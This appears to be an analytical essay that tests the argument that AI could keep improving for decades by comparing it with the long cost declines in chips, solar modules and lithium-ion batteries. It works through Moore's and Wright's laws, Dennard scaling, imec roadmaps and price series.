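# What semiconductors, solar cells and batteries show about how long AI could keep improving

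## What the argument from precedent claims, and the measures it uses

The argument from precedent, which some people make, is that artificial intelligence (AI) could keep improving for as long as some older technologies did. Computer chips, solar modules and lithium-ion batteries each became cheaper for decades, at fairly steady percentage rates. AI systems have also been getting cheaper and more capable for several years. A *run of improvement* is a period in which a technology's cost for a fixed service, or its performance per dollar, keeps improving at a roughly steady percentage rate.

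The best-known example of sustained improvement is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. It goes back to a 1965 prediction by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, and since 1975 the usual figure for the interval has been two years. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) treats Moore's law as the natural historical analogy for AI, but describes it as an expectation around which companies organised their investment, not a law of nature. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that simply extending the trend worked reasonably well for Moore's law.

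In steps, the argument runs:

1. Some technologies improved at a steady rate for decades.
2. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that made their improvement last.
3. So AI could keep improving for decades.

The first premise is well documented, but its examples may be unrepresentative. People know about chips and solar modules because they kept improving. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* says that most technologies do not get steadily cheaper as production grows, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) suggests that improvement is more widespread. In its data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, even beer production improves roughly exponentially, though more slowly than information technology. But Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used whatever data they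 could get. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used a similar collection in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and acknowledge that it comes from cost curves already in the literature, not from a representative sample.

The second premise is harder to check, because nobody has a settled list of the relevant respects. Even the older technologies may not be alike. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, by a former solar researcher, rejects the idea that solar panels and batteries follow a decline like that of chips. Chips are also an ingredient of AI as well as a precedent for it. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* attributes years of AI progress to better hardware, so part of AI's improvement comes from chips and would slow if they stalled. AI can also contribute to its own improvement. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*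 (2025), most new technologies give researchers at best a one-off boost, whereas better AI could find better algorithms, which would make AI better again. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A strong loop would make the older technologies a poor guide to how fast AI improves, and AI could stop improving after fewer years if it reached its limits sooner.

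The argument concludes only that AI *could* have decades of improvement left, and a single long run in another technology is enough to support that. To say that AI *probably* has decades left, one would need to know how often such runs ended early. Extending the trend line doesn't help, because extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a plateau, a limitation listed in the 2026 review of forecasting methods. Others object that every exponential eventually flattens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants this but points out that it leaves the date open.

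### Two formulas for falling cost

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe a pattern in which costs fall exponentially with time, at a rate that differs from one technology to the next. As a formula:

c(t) = c0·exp(−mt)

Here c(t) is the cost of one unit after t years, c0 is the cost at the start and m is the rate of decline. If m is 0.1, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves about every seven years. Some papers call this a generalised Moore's law, but *exponential trend in time* is a safer name because Moore counted components and this formula describes cost. Time is the only variable on the right-hand side, so the formula, taken literally, implies that progress doesn't depend on what anyone builds or spends.

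Wright's law puts production where the first formula has time. The aerospace engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 from the costs of aeroplanes:

c = c0·Q^(−w)

Q is cumulative production, the total number of units made so far, as a multiple of the starting amount. Each time Q doubles, the cost falls to 2^(−w) times its previous value. The percentage saved per doubling, 1 − 2^(−w), is the *learning rate*. A w of about 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%.

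Two points on a curve are enough for a rough estimate. In the figures that Our World in Data gives for solar modules, the price fell from $106.09 per watt in 1976 to about $0.38 in 2019, a factor of 281, while cumulative capacity doubled almost 21 times. Spread evenly, that is a division by 1.31 at each doubling, or a learning rate of about 24%. (The site's own footnote arrives at 19.3% from the same numbers through a slip in the last step. The 20% in its main text matches the average across published studies that it cites.)

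The two formulas are closely related, as the researcher Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, so that Q = exp(gt). Put that into Wright's law and the result is c = c0·exp(−wgt), which is an exponential trend in time with

m = w·g

When annual production has been growing exponentially for a while, cumulative production grows at the same rate, so g can stand for either. If the learning rate is 20% and production grows 30% a year, the exponent w is 0.32, g is ln(1.3), or about 0.26, and m is about 0.084. The cost then falls by about 8% a year.

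Real data fit the relation well. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated w at 0.380 and the growth rate of cumulative production at 0.318. The product, 0.121, matches the rate of cost decline they measured directly. In their table, DRAM, the standard memory chip, and ethanolamine, an industrial chemical, have similar learning rates of about 38% and 40%. Yet the cost of DRAM fell by about 36% a year and that of ethanolamine by less than 6%. Nearly all of this difference came from production growth, as the cumulative output of DRAM grew by almost 90% a year and that of ethanolamine by about 8%.

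The yearly fall in costs can therefore slow even if the learning rate stays the same. In the example with 30% growth, cumulative production doubles every 2.6 years. If annual production then stops growing, the next doubling takes a little over four years, the one after that almost nine, and the third about seventeen. Each doubling still lowers the cost by 20%. A chart of cost against years would show the decline slowing, even though the trend against cumulative production had not changed.

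Whether this would happen depends on whether production causes the cost to fall. Lower costs may instead cause higher production, since a cheaper product sells more, and Lafond and colleagues leave that possibility open. The Second World War offers a partial test, because military need, rather than low prices, drove demand for weapons. Our World in Data describes a study of that period by Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer, which found that prices fell as wartime production surged, and fell more slowly once the war ended and demand shrank. That favours Wright's reading. The two formulas are hard to tell apart in peacetime data because production usually grows exponentially, and in statistical tests across many technologies their forecasts are about equally accurate. Their forecasts differ mainly when growth in production slows, which matters most for how long a run lasts.

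### Price, cost and capability

Both formulas describe cost, the value of what a producer uses up to make one unit, but most of the data are prices, which are what buyers pay. Lafond and colleagues would have preferred costs but often had only prices, including for solar modules, and they warn of bias wherever the two change at different rates. This difference can account for much of a trend over two or three years, but it matters less over several decades because a profit margin can shrink only so far.

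The gap between price and cost matters for AI because its price record is short. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's effective price had fallen 38% since the start of August and Anthropic's 22%. Cheaper operation may explain some of that, but Fortune attributes the falls to competition and says Anthropic is losing its ability to charge more than OpenAI. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of usage data, found that models with openly available weights cost buyers 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. It is hard to explain a difference that large by running costs alone. Prices can also be below cost. In a comment on *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), Nils Lehr noted that if investors cover AI companies' losses, part of the price fall is a subsidy.

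Roodman and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, track the *price of a fixed capability*, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score on a given test. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, a price lower by a factor of 725.

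That is a different quantity from the best capability available, which has been rising and getting more expensive. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of training the most advanced language models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. An essay from Epoch AI connects the two by explaining that a new, harder task costs a lot per use when a model first manages it, but the price of that ability then drops quickly. So the claims that AI is getting cheaper and that it is getting more expensive can both be true in the same year.

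A watt of solar capacity did the same job in 2019 as in 1976, so solar's record shows a fixed service becoming cheaper. That makes it evidence about the price of a fixed AI capability, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will learn to do things that no AI can do now, which is the question people who worry or hope about AI's future mostly have in mind. Chips come closer to covering both questions, because cheaper components also made new kinds of machine possible.

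### Three inputs to AI capability

Three things go into what AI can do at a given time. The *price-performance* of chips is the amount of computation that one dollar buys. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance. The third input is spending. To a first approximation they multiply:

effective computation = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

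Suppose, for illustration, that in one year spending triples, chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective computation then grows 12.6-fold. The price of a fixed capability depends only on chips, algorithms and profit margins, so if margins stay the same, it falls by a factor of 4.2. If spending stopped growing, the best capability would advance more slowly, but existing capabilities could keep getting cheaper, at least until smaller research budgets slowed progress in chips and algorithms.

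Spending differs from the other measures because a larger budget is not an improvement in the technology. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Starting from $40 billion a year, three more years of fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's spending to roughly $2.6 trillion a year. Spending growth will have to slow long before physical limits constrain it.

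Hardware and efficiency are harder to separate than the formula suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so counting operations misses much of the gain. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Forethought divides the inputs differently, into software, chip technology and chip production, and expects each to reach its own plateau eventually.

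AI also has a rough counterpart to Wright's law. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* starts from scaling laws in which a model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used in training, just as cost falls as a power of cumulative production. In both cases, each further step requires multiplying the input. If computation stops growing exponentially, AI's progress per year can therefore slow even while the scaling law holds perfectly.

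### Years or multiples

A run of improvement can be measured by its length in years or by its total improvement, the factor by which the technology is better at the end than at the start. The two measures can rank the same technologies very differently. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of Epoch AI's price comparison, gives average rates for the older technologies. Lithium-ion batteries became 1.16 times cheaper each year from 1991 to 2024, and computation became 1.51 times cheaper each year from 1940 to 2001. Compounded over 33 years, the battery rate gives a factor of about 130, or seven halvings of the price. The computation rate, compounded over 61 years, gives a factor of about 80 billion, or 36 halvings. Computation's run lasted less than twice as long as the batteries' run but included about five times as many halvings.

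AI's prices have fallen about tenfold a year. If that decline lasted as many years as the decline in battery prices, it would continue for 33 years. If it lasted only as many halvings, it would end after a little over two years. The choice of measure therefore largely determines how long the battery precedent suggests AI's prices could keep falling.

Whether to measure a run of improvement by its total multiple or by its length in years depends on what ends it. A physical ceiling limits the total multiple, so a faster technology reaches it sooner. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a calculation that the limits on an ideal computer rule out Moore's law beyond the year 2250, assuming a doubling every 18 months. With a doubling every three years, computers would not reach the same ceiling until about 2500. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also starts from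 a multiple, a further 10,000-fold growth in the largest training runs before power and other constraints intervene, and then converts it into time, likely well under a decade. But factories take years to build and engineers take years to train, and a run of improvement that depended mainly on such things might last a similar number of years whatever its speed.

Astral Codex Ten proposes that someone who knows nothing about a trend's causes should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. For AI, counting from 2019, that means about seven more years, with a 22% chance of less than two. Counting halvings instead of years would give the same forecast for a single trend at a constant rate, because halvings then accumulate in proportion to years. The two measures give different forecasts when the expected length comes from a different technology that improved at a different speed,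 as it always does in the argument from precedent.

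## The record of semiconductors, 1959 to 2026

"Moore's law" has come to mean almost any improvement in computer chips, including how many components they hold and how densely, what each component costs, how fast it switches, how much energy a calculation takes and how much computation a dollar buys. For decades all of these improved together, and it hardly mattered which one people meant. But they slowed down at different times, so how long chips kept improving depends on which measure is used.

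### From doubling every year to every two years

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries many components, mostly transistors, which are electrical switches. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip. At any time, therefore, some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to be about 1,000 in 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much to make. The number had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, which would mean 65,000 components on a chip by 1975.

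According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964. His figure of 65,000 comes from doubling the single transistor of 1959 every year for sixteen years.

The forecast held anyway. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had roughly doubled every year, and he split the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger. Finer lines fitted about 32 times as many components into the same area. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", such as giving less of the surface to wiring and insulation. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer at the same pace. But he expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four, because the best designs already wasted little silicon.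 He therefore predicted the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* instead attributes the revision to a shift of attention from memory chips to processors, whose circuits are less dense. Moore's own calculation does not rely on that shift. In his account, the apparently smooth exponential was the product of three separate trends. The largest ended after 16 years, and the total then kept growing but took twice as long to double.

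Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, has the newest data on whether transistor counts still double every two years. He and colleagues at MIT have built a database of processors, and Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, published a first chart from it in October. The chart compares the average number of transistors on each year's central processing units (CPUs, the general-purpose processors in computers) from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years. Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". However, Moore plotted the most complex chips of each year rather than the average. If manufacturers released more small, cheap processors, the average would fall behind the line even if transistor counts on the largest chips still doubled every two years.

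Chipmakers have said much the same, however. In late 2023 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said the doubling time was closer to three years, according to Money.bg's *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете*, a Bulgarian account of the end of Moore's law. Lengthening the doubling time from two years to three lowers annual growth from 41% to 26%.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

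A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors and ran at up to 740 kilohertz, as Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues record in *CPU DB*. By about 2005 the fastest processors ran at nearly 4 gigahertz. That is a 5,400-fold increase in 34 years, or about 29% a year. Since then clock speeds have risen very little.

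The increase depended on Dennard scaling, a rule that the engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage by one volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage in the same proportion. Then:

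1. Each transistor takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7), so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. C falls to 0.7 of its former value, and V² falls to about half.
3. Smaller transistors switch faster, so f can rise by about 40%.
4. The power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about half.
5. Twice as many transistors at half the power each use the same power per unit of area as before.

Each generation of chips could therefore have twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, without getting hotter. Moore had already noticed in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster at the same power per area.

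Dennard's rule failed because the supply voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and the supply has to stay well above it. Engineers can lower the threshold too, but then more current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains that Dennard's rule overlooked both the leakage and the threshold, which together set a minimum power per transistor. If the voltage stays constant, V² no longer falls in step 2. The power per transistor then stays the same, and the power per unit of area doubles with every generation. Even at a constant clock speed, the power per unit of area would rise by 40%.

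Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 because of this "power wall". *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* dates the first signs of trouble to around 2005. It comes from Imec, a Belgian research institute that develops chip technology with the main manufacturers. A chart of clock speeds up to 2000 would have given little hint of the power wall, because leakage was negligible in large transistors and became important only as they shrank.

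### What replaced faster clocks

Manufacturers kept getting more transistors in each generation and had to find another use for them, such as putting several processors, or cores, on a chip. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes core counts rising from one to 16, 32 or more. Extra cores speed up only work that a program can divide among them, whereas a faster clock had sped up nearly everything.

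Another was to specialise. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do many simple calculations at once, which suits AI because most of its work is multiplying large tables of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles the specifications of 102 NVIDIA chips released from 2007 to 2025. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that AI uses heavily, doubled every 1.43 years. It grew by 69% a year for the fastest chip of each year, slightly below the rate for desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked.

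Some of this improvement will be hard to repeat. NVIDIA raised 16-bit speed about tenfold by adding hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and special units for multiplying tables of them in 2017. It has also taken silicon away from other uses. Its best chips' speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, peaked in 2022 and has fallen since. Power use has also risen, from 171 watts for the top model of 2007 to 1,100 watts for the top model of 2025.

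Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier told MIT News that the gains from Moore's law had been so large that specialised chips could not make up for its slowing in many applications. They seem to have come closest in AI.

The change to specialised chips also affects the record for energy. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* reports that energy per operation fell from about 100 joules in the 1940s to around a picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) in recent AI chips. Efficiency doubled about every 1.57 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. The paper also reports that improvement is now slowing as silicon circuits approach an estimated floor of a tenth of a picojoule. Yet Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit operations per watt in the top NVIDIA chips also doubled every 1.57 years, up to 2025. Both results can hold if most of the recent gain came from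 doing simpler arithmetic in specialised units, not from transistors that need less energy. In that case the gain depends on how simple the arithmetic can get.

Engineers also changed the transistor itself. When a transistor is very short, its gate, the part that turns the current on and off, can't fully shut the current off, and some leaks through. Engineers reduced the leakage by surrounding more of the channel, the path the current takes, with the gate. Flat transistors had a gate across the top, the next design had one on three sides of a thin fin, and the newest, the nanosheet, has one on all four sides. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of nanosheet chips in the last quarter of 2025. According to Money.bg, they are 10% to 15% faster than the previous generation at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power. Under Dennard scaling, each generation made transistors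 40% faster and halved the power each one used at the same time.

### Imec's roadmap into the 2040s

The remaining direction is upwards. Transistors come in two complementary types, which normally sit side by side, but a complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks one on top of the other. Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, published in September 2026, expects nanosheets to last until a generation called A10. CFETs would most likely arrive with the next generation, A7, and last until at least A3. Imec's earlier roadmap page goes on to A2, where even a CFET would need a channel so thin that silicon no longer conducts well. Sheets of other materials, less than a nanometre thick, would have to replace the silicon. The A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, but the names are only labels, and no part of an A10 chip needs to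 measure ten ångströms.

Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives dates and dimensions that imply how fast density should rise. A common proxy for the area of a basic logic circuit is the distance between neighbouring gates times the height of a standard cell, a building block of chip designs. Imec puts these at 48 and 132 nanometres for today's 2-nanometre generation, and at 39 and 50 nanometres for A3 in 2038. The area would therefore shrink by a factor of 3.25 in 12 years, which means density would double about every seven years. Most of the reduction comes from shorter cells, made possible partly by stacking. The distance between gates shrinks much less, and stays at 42 nanometres from A10 through A5.

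Published versions of the roadmap disagree about the later dates. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) puts A2 at around 2041. Mujtaba, in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, puts it at 2043, with a further generation in 2046, and notes that the years mark the end of development, not the start of production. The materials for A2 are a long way from production. Processors made from them have about as many transistors as the Intel 4004 had in 1971, according to *Chips in the Flatland* (2026). Imec lists unsolved problems in making electrical contacts, adjusting the materials' conductivity and combining the two types of transistor. So the roadmap sets out another 15 or 20 years of progress, but at less than a third of the pace that Moore described in 1975. It does not assume that everything will go into one layer, and stacking whole chips could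 raise the number of transistors in a package faster than this.

### Whether transistors are still getting cheaper

A common claim is that the cost per transistor stopped falling after about 2012. The cost is a simple ratio:

cost per transistor = cost of processed silicon per unit of area ÷ transistors per unit of area

Each new generation needs more manufacturing steps and more expensive machines, which raises the cost of processed silicon, so transistors get cheaper only if density rises faster than that cost. If the cost of processed silicon grows 10% a year and density doubles every three years, the cost per transistor falls by about 13% a year. If density doubles every seven years, as in imec's plans, the cost per transistor barely falls.

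Kenneth Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021) reports that the cost of making a transistor fell by an average of 20% to 30% a year from the mid-1960s, "while it lasted". *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026), an industry newsletter's report on a chip engineering conference, says that density, power and chip cost now improve very slowly. For example, according to Mujtaba, the area of the memory cells built into processors shrank quickly until about 2010 but has lately hardly shrunk at all. A cell that takes up the same area on more expensive silicon costs more.

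The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel take the other side. Official US statistics suggested that chip prices had nearly stopped falling, which seemed odd while chips were still getting more powerful. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* describes their explanation, which is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks each product's list price over time and enters every new product as a separate item. If a new chip does twice as much for the same price as the old one, the index records no change. The index picks up progress only when manufacturers cut the prices of old chips as better ones arrive.

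That is a good objection to the price index, but Byrne, Oliner and Sichel measured what buyers pay for performance, while Flamm's figure is what manufacturers pay to make a transistor. Performance per dollar can improve while transistors cost the same, if designers use them better, and the GPU record suggests that this happened. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41% a year between 2007 and 2025, a period that includes the supposed break of 2012. The evidence favours a severe slowdown in the decline of transistor costs. It is hard for outsiders to establish whether those costs have stopped falling altogether, and since when, because manufacturers don't disclose them.

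### Computation per dollar since the 1940s

Of these series, computation per dollar is the closest to what a buyer of computing wants, and it begins before the chip was invented. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several attempts to measure it. The number of instructions per second that a dollar buys has grown tenfold roughly every five years since the 1940s, after little or no progress before then. In one data set, computation per dollar improved by 14.2 orders of magnitude from 1940 to 2014, or about 47 doublings.

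The economist William Nordhaus found that computation per dollar grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, but by under 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% after 1980. The number of components on a chip, Moore's own measure, grew fastest during the slower period, doubling every year for much of it.

Computing per dollar had a second slow period from 2011 to 2017. AI Impacts found that the cheapest hardware was then on course to take 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold, which is 15% to 26% a year. Someone looking at the series in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that the long run of improvement was over. Epoch AI has since measured growth of 49% a year, after inflation, for AI chips between 2023 and 2025. The AI Impacts figure is for general 32-bit arithmetic on the cheapest hardware, while Epoch AI's is for the low-precision arithmetic of AI chips, weighted by what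 companies bought. Part of the recovery therefore comes from counting a different kind of computation, the kind relevant to AI.

### What AI buyers pay

The 49% is an average over an uneven period. Epoch AI divides the combined peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. This ratio grew only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation took over. A given chip gets cheaper only slowly. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100, the main AI chip of 2023, at $30,000 that year and $26,000 two years later. Most of the gain comes when buyers move to a new generation, so a trend from two or three years of data depends heavily on where it starts and ends. But a longer comparison gives a similar rate. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and has about 200 times the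 performance. Its performance per dollar is 37 times the P100's, which over nine years is again 49% a year.

Profit margins are a large part of the price of AI chips. Google designs its TPU v6e for itself and gets it from its manufacturing partners at close to cost. The TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Competition could therefore account for some of the future fall in prices, without any progress in chips.

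All these figures are for peak arithmetic, but running an AI model also means moving a great deal of data in and out of memory. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* points out that the supply of data, rather than arithmetic, is often the bottleneck in modern AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that from 2007 to 2025, memory capacity per dollar in NVIDIA's datacentre chips grew by 9% a year, and the speed of access to that memory, per dollar, grew by 8%. At those rates, doubling takes eight or nine years. Buyers whose work depends mostly on memory have therefore gained much less than the 49% suggests.

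In July, Woods and Wong (2026) reported for NPR, in *Massive demand from AI data centers drives up computer memory prices*, that some memory products had at least doubled in price in a year. They quote an estimate by Steve Burke, who runs a computer hardware website, that OpenAI's Stargate data centres alone need 40% of the world's supply. When the cost of DRAM was falling 36% a year, as in the older data of Lafond and colleagues, a doubling in price would have undone about a year and a half of that decline. At the 9% a year of GPU memory, it undoes eight years. High demand caused the rise, so it is not evidence that manufacturers have stopped getting better at making memory, and prices may fall again once they have built more factories. But the growth of AI is making one of its inputs more expensive, at least for now.

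Arithmetic on chips was still getting cheaper for AI buyers at the end of 2025. The rate of 49% a year was a little below Nordhaus's average of 55% for 1940 to 2001, and well below the 80% or so that he found after 1980. Memory, however, was getting more expensive in 2026. Epoch AI's series ends in the fourth quarter of 2025, before most of that rise, so it doesn't show whether complete AI systems still got cheaper relative to their performance in 2026.

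### How long each run lasted

The lengths and totals below follow from the figures above. Several of the end dates are approximate, because most of these trends slowed gradually.

| Measure | Steady improvement | Total over that period | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, doubling every year | 1959–1975 (16 years) | 16 doublings | Doubling every two years |
| Components per chip, doubling every two years | 1975 to some time before 2023 (under 48 years) | At most 24 doublings | Doubling nearer every three years |
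| Density | 1959 to about 2010 for on-board memory cells (about 50 years) | 3,200-fold by 1975 alone | Logic: one doubling in about seven years on imec's roadmap |
| Clock speed | 1971 to about 2005 (34 years) | 12 doublings | Almost flat |
| Cost per transistor | Mid-1960s to about 2012, disputed (about 47 years) | 15 to 24 halvings | Falling slowly, or not at all |
| Energy per operation | 1940s to the 2010s (about 70 years) | At least 40 halvings | Flattening in general, still falling for 16-bit arithmetic |
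| Computation per dollar | 1940s to 2025, with slow periods (about 80 years) | 47 doublings by 2014 | Up 49% a year for AI chips, 2023–2025 |

Clock speed stopped rising when the one mechanism it depended on failed. Computation per dollar has improved for more than twice as long because buyers don't care how the computation is done. Engineers went from vacuum tubes to transistors, then from faster clocks to more cores, and then to chips that do little except multiply tables of numbers. Because the 80-year record depended on these replacements, it is a precedent for AI only to the extent that AI researchers can also find a new method when an old one runs out.

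## The record of solar modules and lithium-ion batteries

Solar modules and lithium-ion batteries have simpler records than chips. Sellers price modules by the watt of peak output and batteries by the kilowatt-hour of storage, and neither unit has changed in meaning since the first products went on sale. Each technology therefore has one main price series, while chips have seven or more. Both prices have fallen by well over 95%, but the declines were uneven even before both prices rose in 2026.

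### Solar module prices since the 1950s

The first solar modules powered satellites. The first buyers on the ground, in the 1970s, needed power where a grid connection was expensive, such as at lighthouses and remote railway crossings. The 1976 price of $106 per watt was already 94% below the 1956 price, according to the caption of an Our World in Data chart, *Solar pv prices vs cumulative capacity*. That implies modules cost nearly $1,800 per watt in 1956.

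Yearly figures start in 1975. Rosling (2023), in *Solar panel price trend*, lists them in 2021 dollars. A watt cost $115 in 1975 and $0.26 in 2022, which is a 450-fold fall, or nearly nine halvings. The average decline was 12% a year for 47 years. (This version of the series has $87 for 1976 instead of $106, so the earliest prices are only approximate.)

Wright's law for solar modules, with its learning rate of about 20%, is also called Swanson's law, after Richard Swanson, the founder of the manufacturer SunPower. The 20% is less settled than the word "law" suggests. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) cites a review in which the average learning rate was 23% and the highest estimate was four times the lowest. One reason is that studies cover different years, and in Rosling's figures the years make a great difference:

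| Period | Price per watt (2021 dollars) | Fall per year | Fall per doubling of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1988 | $115 to $9.85 | 17% | 26% |
| 1988–2008 | $9.85 to $4.15 | 4% | 12% |
| 2008–2022 | $4.15 to $0.26 | 18% | 36% |

None of the three periods has a learning rate near 20%. In the middle one, the price took twenty years to fall by slightly more than half. Solar's rapid improvement resumed within two years of 2008, though someone looking back from that year could have concluded that it had ended in the 1980s.

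A shortage of polysilicon explains part of the slow period. Manufacturers make most solar cells from this highly purified form of silicon, and *Revisiting Thin Silicon for Photovoltaics* (2019) describes how the shortage caused large price increases in the mid-2000s. Module prices rose from $4.11 per watt in 2004 to $4.56 in 2007, although cumulative capacity almost tripled. By 2010 they had fallen to $2.15.

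By 2012, about eight years after the stall began, solar modules were cheaper than an uninterrupted 20% learning rate would have made them. Reducing the 2004 price by 20% for every doubling of capacity gives $1.48 for 2011 and $1.33 for 2012. The actual prices were $1.77 and $0.95. An earlier and smaller price rise, of 7% between 1988 and 1990, had reversed by 1991.

Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources, which cover 1975 to 2003, 2004 to 2009, and 2010 onwards. The stall begins in 2004, the first year of the second source, so the join may account for some of its shape. This weakness in the series is not serious, because the shortage is well documented.

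### Modules and complete solar farms

A solar farm also needs frames, wiring, land, labour and inverters, which convert the modules' direct current to the grid's alternating current. By 2016 the module made up less than half the cost of a complete system, according to *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016), and installation costs had limited room to fall.

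Cheaper modules can lower the cost of a solar system only so far, because modules are only part of that cost. Suppose the module is 40% of the total. Halving its price lowers the total by 20%, and halving it again takes off another 10% of the original total. Even free modules would lower the total by only 40%. More efficient modules also help, because they produce more power from the same frames and labour. The other components can get cheaper too, but perhaps less uniformly from place to place. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* notes that researchers often treat the learning that lowers module costs as global, while some emphasise local causes for the rest of the system.

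pv magazine's *Solar LCOE to fall 30% by 2035, says BloombergNEF* (2026) gives figures for the cost of solar electricity, which is the lifetime cost of a solar farm divided by the electricity it produces. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, put this at $39 per megawatt-hour for a typical farm in 2025, compared with a little over $60 at the start of the decade. The 2025 figure was 6% higher than the year before. BloombergNEF blamed supply chains, poorer sites and market reforms in China. It expects a fall of 30% by 2035, which is about 3.5% a year, much slower than the 12% a year that modules averaged over 47 years.

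The distinction also explains some conflicting accounts. Business Renewables Centre-Canada reports that solar prices rose by 30% to 100% between 2021 and 2023. In Rosling's data, the module price fell by 4% in 2022, so at least part of that rise must have been in other costs or in particular markets.

The price of a fixed AI capability leaves out what a business pays to connect the model to its own systems and check its work, just as the price of a solar module leaves out the frame and the installation labour.

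### Solar prices in 2026

In November 2025, Chinese manufacturers were exporting standard modules for $0.088 per watt, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide as rebate concerns ease* (2025). (TOPCon is the most common type of cell.) A year later the price was 20% higher, at $0.106, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). It had reached about $0.12 in between. These are Chinese export prices in current dollars, while the long series uses inflation-adjusted prices in Europe for its recent years, so the two can't be combined into one series.

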